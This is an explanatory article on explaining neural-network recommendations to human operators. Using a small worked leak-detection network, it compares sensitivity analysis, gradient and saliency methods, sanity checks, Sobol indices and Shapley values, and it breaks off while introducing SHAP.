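# Explaining neural-network recommendations to human operators: sensitivity analysis, Shapley values and their limits

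## What an operator needs from an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods that help people understand the outputs of machine-learning models. Much of the work concerns neural networks, whose calculations are usually too long for anyone to follow. One of its main uses is in decision support, where a system scores a case or recommends an action and a person, the operator, makes the decision. The operator may run a chemical plant, treat patients or review card payments for fraud. The screen often shows a score for each input beside the recommendation, as a guide to how much that input mattered. Two common ways of producing these scores are sensitivity analysis, which changes an input and records how the output changes, and Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide the output among the inputs.

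Operators have practical reasons for wanting more than a bare recommendation. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), process plant operators monitor the process, manage alarms, diagnose faults and take control actions, and they suddenly become critical when the automation fails, even if they had little to do until then. Fraud analysts similarly review a model's scores under limits of time, attention and regulation, as Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort in their buildings, and *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) warns that an operator who does not trust a system will disable it. For nuclear plants, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) argue in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* that operators need to know why and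 how something is wrong to choose the best corrective action.

### A network as a function from readings to a score

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns a number, the score. A feature may be a sensor reading, a laboratory value or the size of a payment. The network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule replaces any negative sum with zero, written max(0, ·), and units that use it are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Later units take the results of earlier ones as inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of past cases.

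A network small enough to work through by hand shows all of this. Suppose that a plant uses one to advise on leaks, with three features, each running from 0 to 1:

- x1, the pressure drop at sensor A
- x2, the temperature rise
- x3, the pressure drop at sensor B, a duplicate instrument whose reading always copies A

Between the inputs and the output lie two hidden units, and the score is

f = 6·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 2·max(0, x1)

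The network gives x3 no weight. It recommends the leak procedure when f is at least 4.

| Pressure drop, x1 | Temperature rise, x2 | 6·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | 2·max(0, x1) | Score f | Leak procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | Yes |

A full pressure drop alone brings the score to 2, a full temperature rise alone leaves it at 0, and the two together bring it to 8. Six of those eight points appear only when both readings are high, which is called an interaction. The case to explain is (1, 1, 1), where all three readings are at their maximum, the score is 8, and the screen shows the operator a recommendation to start the leak procedure.

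### Why the weights do not explain the advice

In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, showing the operator the weights is enough to explain the score. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) points out that the size and sign of each weight directly indicate the feature's contribution. If the plant's score were 3·x1 + 5·x2, a full rise in temperature (x2) would add 5 points at any pressure.

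The leak network has no such number for temperature, because the effect of temperature depends on the reading from sensor A. Raising the temperature reading from 0 to 1 adds 6 points to the score when sensor A reads 1, but does not change the score when sensor A reads 0. The formula multiplies the hidden unit that contains x2 by 6, which suggests a strong influence, but a table of weights does not show an operator which of these two situations the plant is in.

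Networks with different weights can also behave identically. Replacing 6·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) with 3·max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2) leaves every score unchanged, but an operator comparing the two sets of weights would find different numbers almost everywhere in that unit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that training can arrive at either of two such sets, depending on factors such as its starting values. The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) lists the lack of a unique solution among the things that make deep models less transparent.

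Size also makes a network hard to understand. The leak network has about ten numbers, which a patient engineer could learn to read, but practical networks have at least thousands of weights and often vastly more. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or a trade secret, and places deep networks mostly in the first category. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that linear models also become hard to read when they have very many features, or features that engineers have processed so heavily that no single one means much.

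### Four questions behind "why?"

An operator facing the leak recommendation can ask which readings mattered, what would change the advice, whether the advice is right this time, and how the network arrived at it. An operator who asks "why?" may mean any of these questions, and each requires different information to answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for a research programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, lists "Why did you do that?" separately from "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?". *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) sorts user questions into nine categories and matches the available explanation methods to six of them.

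The question of which readings mattered is about features. In the leak case, sensor A and the temperature affected the score, but sensor B did not, because the network multiplies its reading by zero. It is harder to say how much A mattered compared with the temperature, because most of the score depends on the two together.

The operator needs a threshold to know what would change the advice. With the temperature reading at 1, the score is 8·x1, so the recommendation no longer applies once sensor A reads below one half. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) cite a definition of counterfactual explanations as descriptions of the smallest change to the features that turns the output into a specified different one. A list of important features doesn't include that change. One practitioner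 told Liao and colleagues about a sales tool whose explanation could attribute a garment's poor expected sales to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have made any difference.

Whether the advice is right this time depends on the plant as well as the network. If a fault makes both pressure sensors read 1 on a hot day, the score is 8 even though there is no leak. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, because an explanation can correctly describe how a system reached a wrong answer. To judge the advice, an operator would want other evidence, such as the network's record on similar cases, an independent check of the instruments, or a warning that the case lies outside what the system was designed for. In the NIST report's example, a bird-recognition system that receives a picture of an apple should report that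 it found no bird, rather than name a species.

Explaining how the network arrived at its output means describing its internal steps. In the leak case they fit into one sentence: each hidden unit outputs 1, the network multiplies one by 6 and the other by 2, and the sum of 8 exceeds the threshold of 4. A large network goes through the same kind of steps, but far too many for anyone to read, and a ranking of inputs does not describe them. In Rudin's example of an image classifier, maps of the regions that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, so a user who knew where the evidence lay still did not know how the network had used it.

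There is some evidence on which of these questions people ask. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about the users of their products. Questions about why a system had given a particular output came up for every product and often ranked at the top. Questions about what would change an output ranked low, with only three examples, and questions about performance repeatedly came last, which surprised the researchers. This evidence is second-hand and comes from one company. Few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, and the researchers noted that demand might change once users knew of them. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) reports on users directly, nine doctors and research nurses who were asked what they would want to know about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.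 One participant, who had long experience with AI systems, asked one question about the output and four "why" questions, which is consistent with the IBM findings but comes from only one person.

In the interviews, a designer of supply-chain software also explained that users who learn of a late delivery need to know the cause to choose their next step. They can do nothing about bad weather, the designer said, but a smaller problem may need only a phone call. A list of feature scores can point to the cause only if the model's features include it or something correlated with it.

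Researchers build attributions to show which readings mattered, but even when attributions do this well, they may be a poor guide to action. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that monitor and assist factory workers, says that scores from standard methods make sense to data scientists but rarely give operators anything to act on. These methods include SHAP, a family of methods and software that computes Shapley values for model outputs. In the survey's example, a fatigue monitor, SHAP identified chest angular velocity and maximum heart rate as the dominant predictors. A supervisor who reads that still has to work out whether the worker needs a break.

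### Attributions, local and global

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution formally for a function F that represents the network, an input x = (x1, …, xn), and a baseline x′, a reference input for comparison. The attribution is a list of numbers (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of xi to F(x). In the leak case there are three numbers, one for each reading, and a natural baseline is the quiet plant at (0, 0, 0), where the score is 0. They justify using a baseline by pointing to everyday blame, in which people who hold something responsible for an outcome implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened in its absence. The definition does not determine the numbers themselves. Six of the eight points in the leak case come from pressure and temperature jointly, and every method needs a rule for dividing them between the two readings.

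An attribution is local when it concerns one output, such as the score of 8 at (1, 1, 1), and global when it concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as all the readings of the past year. The two can differ sharply. In a year with hardly any pressure drops, the temperature reading would almost never have changed the leak score, so a global list would rank it as unimportant, even though that reading raises the score from 2 to 8 in the case on the operator's screen. *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022) similarly treats the importance of plant parameters as local, because it varied with the event that had started the fault.

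### Explaining afterwards, or reading the model itself

Most attributions are post-hoc explanations, which separate software produces by examining a finished model. Many such tools only need to submit inputs and collect outputs. For example, software can query the leak network thousands of times and make a bar chart from the results. The alternative is a model that a person can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules, which needs no separate explanation. Rudin describes one that uses three rules to predict re-arrest from age and number of past crimes. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that is widely used in US courts and takes more than 130 factors.

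The usual reason for using an opaque network is accuracy. Gunning charted learning techniques by accuracy and explainability, with the explainability axis marked "notional". Rudin objects to the version of this chart in DARPA's call for proposals because it was not based on data. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the features are structured and meaningful. In her work on power-grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains for images. Her case is therefore strongest for tables of named readings, which many operators work with. An organisation with such data has good reason to try an interpretable model before it buys software to explain an opaque one.

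### Faithful and plausible

A faithful explanation accurately describes what the model computes. A plausible one convinces people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that it can do so even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. In the duplicate-sensor example, "The score is high because sensor A shows a pressure drop and the temperature has risen" is faithful to the leak network. Naming sensor B instead of A would be equally plausible and would fit every case the plant will produce, since B always copies A, but it would be unfaithful because the network does not use B.

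In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set a more demanding standard. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's reasoning process, and they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. They apply the same test to "inherently interpretable" models, because that label is also a claim that needs to be verified.

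Designers of operator aids can easily aim for plausibility when they should aim for faithfulness. The reactor diagnosis work has a requirement for reasons "that are convincing to the operator", which, taken literally, means plausible reasons. An operator's approval cannot show that an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose software highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

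## Sensitivity analysis: changing an input and watching the output

Sensitivity analysis methods differ in how far they move an input and how many cases they use. Making a tiny change to a reading in one case gives a derivative, and resetting the reading gives what image researchers call an occlusion effect. Permutation importance and Sobol indices vary a reading over a whole set of cases. An operator who sees a bar chart of "sensitivities" needs to know which method produced it, because the methods give different numbers for the same network and support different conclusions about the plant.

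### Derivatives and gradient maps

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xi is the rate at which the score f changes when feature xi changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each feature. When both hidden units of the leak network are active, f = 6·(x1 + x2 − 1) + 2·x1, so the derivatives at (1, 1, 1) are 8 for sensor A, 6 for temperature and 0 for sensor B. An operator can use them to estimate how much a small error in a reading would change the score in this case. If sensor A reads 0.05 too high, the score is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 too high, which is far less than the gap between the score of 8 and the threshold of 4.

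Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to image classifiers, where every pixel is a feature. They approximate the score near a given image I₀ by a linear function, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, whose weights w are the derivatives at I₀. Displaying the size of each derivative as brightness gives a gradient map, also called a saliency map. A single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, so the method is fast even for large images. The maps also show roughly where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to enter a competition for locating objects in photographs, with a network that had never received object locations in training. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on object locations.

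A derivative describes only how the score responds to very small changes in an input. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) the score is 0.8, the hidden unit that combines pressure and temperature outputs zero, and the derivatives are 2, 0 and 0. A small rise in temperature would not change the score, but above 0.6 the unit becomes active, and raising temperature to 1 increases the score to 3.2. An operator who saw only the derivatives could easily conclude, wrongly, that temperature is irrelevant.

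*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem called saturation, in which a feature has a strong effect overall but a small derivative at the input being explained. If the plant's software capped the leak score at 4, for example, all three derivatives at (1, 1, 1) would be zero, even though pressure and temperature had produced the recommendation. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, addresses this by averaging derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input.

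Derivatives also depend on the units. If temperature were measured in degrees, with a full range of 50 degrees, its derivative at (1, 1, 1) would be 6/50 = 0.12 per degree. That would look negligible beside the 8 for pressure, although the network would behave the same way. A chart that ranks features by their derivatives makes sense only if the software has first put the features on comparable scales.

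### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of images tend to be speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, and they showed that the derivatives for one pixel changed markedly between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input several times, computes the gradient M for each noisy copy, and takes the average:

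SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

They recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the input's range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In the leak network at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), 10% noise activates the combined unit in about 8% of the copies, and the averaged derivatives are about 2.5, 0.5 and 0. With 20% noise, the averaged derivatives are about 3.4, 1.4 and 0. Averaging makes the influence of temperature visible, but its measured size depends on the σ the analyst chooses.

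Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare with, so they judged the results by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately describe how the network classifies. A smoother map is more plausible, but their evidence cannot show that it is more faithful. The added noise also creates inputs that could never occur. At (1, 1, 1), about seven out of eight noisy copies contain at least one reading above the instrument's maximum. This is harmless in the leak network, whose formula stays the same there, but a large network has had no training on such inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples.

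### Resetting one reading at a time

A more drastic test is to remove a reading and run the network again. The effect of feature i is

effect of xi = f(x) − f(x with xi reset to a reference value)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded the classifier's output, so the method is called occlusion. It needs one extra run for each feature and no access to the network's weights.

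In the leak case, resetting sensor A to 0 lowers the score from 8 to 0, resetting the temperature lowers it to 2, and resetting sensor B leaves it at 8. The effects are therefore 8, 6 and 0. These happen to equal the derivatives at (1, 1, 1), because the score rises in a straight line as either the sensor A or temperature reading goes from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1. At (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) the derivatives are still 8 and 6, but the reset effects are 5.2 and 3.6. A reset effect shows an operator what would happen to the advice if an instrument failed and its reading went to the reference value. The recommendation would disappear if the reading from either sensor A or the thermometer dropped to 0, so both are worth checking before anyone starts the leak procedure.

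An operator should not read the effects as shares of the score, since 8 and 6 add up to 14 and the score is only 8. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, explain the excess by splitting the change between a starting case and the case of interest into main effects, which each feature produces alone, and interactions. With the quiet plant as the starting case, the main effects are 2 for pressure and 0 for temperature, and the interaction accounts for the other 6 points. Resetting sensor A removes its own 2 points and the joint 6, and resetting the temperature removes the same joint 6 again, so the method counts the interaction twice. Raising one reading at a time from the quiet plant misses the interaction entirely and gives effects of 2, 0 and 0.

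Resetting can also hide a feature's influence when another feature can take its place. Suppose the network used whichever pressure reading was higher, A or B. Resetting either sensor alone would leave the score at 8, because the other would still read 1, so each would have a measured effect of zero. Resetting both together would bring the score to 0. An operator who saw only the individual effects could conclude that pressure played no part in the recommendation, even though the recommendation depended on it.

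The result also depends on the reference value. Resetting the temperature to 0.5 instead of 0 leaves a score of 5, so the temperature's effect is 3 instead of 6 and the recommendation does not change.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a network relies on a feature across many cases. An analyst measures the network's error on past cases with known outcomes, then shuffles the values of one feature among those cases and measures the error again. The increase in error is the feature's importance.

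Suppose the plant's record contains the four combinations of x1 and x2 in equal numbers, and the network's recommendation was right every time. Shuffling the temperature readings changes the recommendation in half the cases where sensor A reads 1 and in no others, so the error rate rises from 0 to 25%. Shuffling sensor A also gives 25%, because the recommendation requires both readings to be high. If the analyst measures the average squared change in the score instead of counting wrong recommendations, sensor A gets 17 and temperature gets 9, because pressure also adds 2 points of its own. Sensor B has an importance of zero by both measures.

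A plant can use these numbers to decide which instruments to maintain most carefully, since they show how much performance would suffer if a reading became uninformative. They are less reliable when features carry the same information. If the network used the average of sensors A and B in place of sensor A alone, shuffling either sensor would give a squared change of only 4.25, because the other would still supply half of the signal. Temperature, at 9, would then rank above both pressure sensors, even though pressure would affect the score as much as before. Shuffling one of the two sensors also produces cases where A and B disagree, which never happens in this plant.

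### Sobol indices

Variance-based sensitivity analysis, whose results are known as Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, starts from the spread of the scores over many cases. It divides the variance of the scores into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong to combinations. Two indices are in common use:

- First-order index of xi: Var(E[f | xi]) / Var(f)
- Total index of xi: E[Var(f | all features except xi)] / Var(f)

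E[f | xi] is the average score among cases with a given value of xi. The first-order index is the share of the score's variance that comes from differences between these averages. The total index is the share that remains, on average, when every feature except xi is known, so it includes every interaction involving xi.

If pressure (x1) and temperature (x2) are independently 0 or 1 at even odds, the scores 0, 2, 0 and 8 are equally likely, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 10.75. The average score is 0 when pressure is 0 and 5 when it is 1. The variance of these two averages is 6.25, or 58% of the total. For temperature, the averages are 1 and 4, and their variance is 2.25, or 21%. The remaining 2.25, also 21%, comes from the interaction between the two inputs. The total indices are 79% for pressure and 42% for temperature. They add up to 121% because both include the interaction.

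For large networks, analysts estimate the indices by sampling. A standard procedure needs N·(d + 2) runs for N samples and d features, so 1,000 samples for a model with three features would take 5,000 runs. Most trained networks can finish these quickly, but slower models can take a long time.

The usual calculation assumes that the features are independent, but duplicate sensors are dependent. In the plant's records, sensor B always equals sensor A, so the average score varies with B exactly as it does with A. The first-order formula would therefore give sensor B an index of 58%, although the network does not use it. The total index for sensor A would be 0%, because B's reading determines A's. Borgonovo and colleagues describe an extension to dependent features that calculates Var(E[f | group]) for every group of features and uses Shapley values to divide the variance among the features.

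### Why a global ranking can mislead about one case

Permutation importance and Sobol indices are global, so they depend on the plant's past cases as well as on the network. The table compares the even-odds plant with a plant that uses the same network but where sensor A reads 1 in only 1% of cases.

| Share of the variance in the score | Pressure drop in 50% of cases | Pressure drop in 1% of cases |
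|---|---|---|
| Pressure, first-order | 58% | 73% |
| Temperature, first-order | 21% | 0.3% |
| Interaction | 21% | 26% |
| Pressure, total | 79% | 99.7% |
| Temperature, total | 42% | 27% |

The plant where leaks are rare is the more realistic of the two, and its first-order index for temperature is close to zero. An operator who sees this on a chart might conclude that temperature hardly matters and ignore a suspect thermometer, even when the recommendation on the screen depends on its reading. The total index, at 27%, is a better warning, but it is still an average over cases that are mostly very different from the one the operator is facing.

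An input with a high global index can also have no effect in a particular case. Temperature has a total index of 42% in the even-odds plant, but when sensor A reads 0, no temperature reading can change the score. Borgonovo and colleagues make the same point about insurance, where the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most across the portfolio. Global indices suit decisions about the whole system, such as which sensors to buy or which features to audit, but an operator deciding about one alarm needs a local calculation.

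### Do gradient maps depend on the network?

Gradient maps of photographs often look convincing because they outline the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks do no better than guessing on new images, so their maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of medical scans, where an explanation that stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses cannot have explained the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

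The plain derivatives of the leak network pass the weight test. Changing its output weights from 6 and 2 to 1 and 5 changes the derivatives at (1, 1, 1) from 8, 6 and 0 to 6, 1 and 0, so a chart that still showed the old values would not describe the changed network.

Plain gradients also passed in the 2018 experiments, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer of an image network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

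With methods that multiply the gradient by the input, including integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost immediately. The outline came largely from the picture itself. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that integrated gradients and several related methods did respond to random weights when computed without the multiplication. Smilkov and colleagues had noted another drawback of multiplying by the input, which is that a feature with the value 0 always receives a score of 0. With sensor A at 1 and the temperature at 0, the low temperature keeps the leak score at 2 instead of 8, but these methods would still give temperature a score of 0.

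Later researchers agreed that an explanation should depend on the model, but disputed the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had influenced the result. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps for the trained and random networks are not evidence against the method. They built tasks without this problem, such as pairs of photographs in which only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed. They concluded that the test might be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

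Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems in the test's scoring and randomisation. Maps score better when they change, which gives noisy methods an unfair advantage because a map of pure noise changes completely every time. Randomising only the layers near the output also leaves the earlier layers intact. If those layers do not respond to part of an image, a faithful map should show no relevance there, either before or after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions in the order each map ranked them, Guided Backpropagation predicted the changes in the output substantially better than plain gradients did. This reverses the 2018 ranking and is good evidence that the weight test alone should not decide which method to use.

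Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test with two new versions. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad scored worse on this version than on the original. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes. No saliency method was consistently best across their tasks.

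Since 2025 the checks have become a routine diagnostic. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists weight randomisation among its tests of fidelity, with variants that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers in either direction. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals when the classifier was randomised, and 0.81 when the last feature block was randomised too. The correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were also randomised. *FedXCrop* treats this as a partial failure of SmoothGrad, but Binder and colleagues' objection applies here too, because some of the similarity may come from the layers that were still intact. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges these shortcomings of the test and uses it only alongside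 others. SplitLRP, one of the methods it examined, produced maps almost identical to the originals after the last three layers were randomised.

Different calculations can also produce similar maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes by which relevance passes back through a network's units, and this comparison can distinguish a trained network from a randomised one even when their maps look alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task.

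The checks are also useful outside image recognition. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the location with the highest attribution changed the next decision in about half of the steps. For one of the network designs, however, this happened only about 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random ones, so some of what the attributions picked out came from the network's design. Testing only the trained network would not have revealed this, and the result would have looked like strong evidence that the attributions were faithful.

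## The Shapley value: dividing a score among the inputs

Resetting one reading at a time gives effects that add up to 14 points for a leak score of 8, because it counts the 6 joint points of pressure and temperature twice. To show the operator each reading's share of the score, the software needs a rule whose shares add up to exactly 8 points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a general version of this problem in 1953. He was studying cooperative games, in which players earn more together than separately, and wanted to know what each player's participation was worth. Roth, in *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, describes Shapley's proposal as a way to put a number on the "value" of playing a game.

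A group can't always divide its earnings by giving each player the amount the group would lose if that player left, because the shares can add up to more than the total. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, shows this with a group that earns 1 when everyone takes part and nothing when anyone is missing. Any one departure would reduce its earnings by 1, so three players would have claims worth 3 with only 1 to share. Resetting one reading at a time follows the same rule.

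### Averaging over orders of arrival

Shapley's solution is to imagine the players arriving one at a time. Each player gets credit for the change in the group's earnings when they arrive, called their marginal contribution. A player's Shapley value is the average of their marginal contributions over all possible orders of arrival. In any one order, the contributions add up to the group's total earnings, because each change starts where the previous one ended. The averages therefore add up to the same total.

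For a network, the features are the players and the score takes the place of the earnings. A coalition S is a subset of the features that the software treats as known, while the rest are absent. The value function v(S) gives the score for each coalition. Here an absent reading counts as 0, its level in the quiet plant, though there are other ways to define absence. Pressure alone is then worth 2, temperature alone 0, and the two together 8. There are two possible orders:

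| Order of arrival | Pressure (sensor A) | Temperature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 |
| Temperature first | 8 − 0 = 8 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Sensor B adds nothing to the score, wherever it comes in the order. Including it raises the number of orders from two to six, but pressure still comes before temperature in half of them, so the Shapley values are 5, 3 and 0.

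With n features there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), but many of them repeat the same calculation. What feature i adds depends only on which features are already present, not on the order in which they came. If the features in S come first, they can arrive in |S|! different orders, where |S| is the number of features in S, and the features that come after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing the product by n! gives the proportion of orders in which exactly S precedes i, and that proportion is the weight in Shapley's formula:

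φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every coalition S that does not contain i

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. Sensor A raises the score by 2 when S is empty, by 8 when S contains only temperature, by 2 when it contains only sensor B, and by 8 when it contains both. Its Shapley value is therefore 2/3 + 8/6 + 2/6 + 8/3 = 5, as before.

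Borgonovo and colleagues give a shorter, equivalent formula that divides every interaction equally among the features involved. Pressure gets the 2 points it produces alone plus half of the 6 joint points, for a total of 5. Temperature produces nothing alone and gets the other 3, so the joint points count once instead of twice.

The Shapley value also gives credit to features that can replace each other. In a network that uses the higher of pressure readings A and B, resetting either sensor alone makes it look irrelevant, but the Shapley values are 2 for each pressure sensor and 4 for temperature. Pressure has 4 points in total, compared with 5 in the network that uses only sensor A, even though both networks give the same score in every case this plant can produce. Temperature gains a point because it follows at least one pressure sensor in four of the six orders, whereas it follows sensor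 A in only three. An operator comparing bars should therefore know whether several of them represent measurements of the same thing.

### Four axioms and one division

Averaging over orders may look like just one reasonable choice among many. Shapley's case for it was a proof that no other rule satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. In their usual modern form there are four:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v of all the features. On a sensor display, the bars account for the whole difference between the current score and the score at the baseline.
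- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every coalition have equal values. Two interchangeable sensors get bars of the same length, whatever their position in the list.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition has a value of 0. Sensor B gets no bar in the leak case.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. If a plant adds the scores of two networks, it can add their bars too.

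The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists the three axioms Shapley used, including a version of efficiency that also covers null players. Names for the axioms vary in machine learning. For example, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses "additivity" for what game theorists call efficiency, the requirement that the values add up to the output.

The proof of uniqueness starts by breaking the value function into joint effects, each of which appears only when every member of a particular group is present. The leak score has two, 2 points for pressure alone and a further 6 when temperature is also present. Finding these effects starts with what each feature produces alone. Subtracting those amounts from the value of each pair gives what the pair adds, and the same process continues for larger groups. For each joint effect, the null-player axiom gives nothing to features outside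 the group, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total. Additivity then requires each feature's shares to be summed across all the joint effects, so only one division satisfies all four axioms.

The leak network's two hidden units happen to produce these two joint effects, so explaining each unit separately gives 3 and 3 for the first and 2 and 0 for the second, which add up to the same 5 and 3. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) showed that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting that game and its subgames, in which only some of the players take part. They do not have to hold for every possible game.

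### From game theory to machine learning

Statisticians were the first to use this idea to measure feature importance. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 proposed a global measure that divides the variance explained by a linear regression among its inputs. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits the local version to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010).

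Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted a method that would work for any classifier, so that users would not have to learn a new kind of explanation whenever a better model replaced the old one. Existing general methods hid one feature at a time, so both values in the logical expression "1 OR 1" appeared irrelevant, because hiding either one leaves the result at 1. Their method uses every subset of features instead. If both values are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expression has a 3/4 chance of being 1. Revealing either value raises that chance to 1, so each value is credited with half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8. They first divided each interaction equally among its features, reasoning that it would not exist without all of them, and then proved that the result was the Shapley value.

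Concerns about discrimination led Datta, Sen and Zick to the Shapley value in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). In their example, a moving company's hiring software approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value and sees no change, but randomising her recorded lifting ability raises approvals by 20%. The software therefore relies on lifting ability, even though gender is correlated with its decisions. Changing one input at a time misses cases where no single input has much influence but a set of them does, such as age and income together. For those cases, Datta, Sen and Zick average an input's contribution across sets, using measures developed to study voting power, including the Shapley value.

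The method became widely known through Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced the name SHAP. Their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had extended Štrumbelj's work. They observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction with a simple sum:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φn·zn, where zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent

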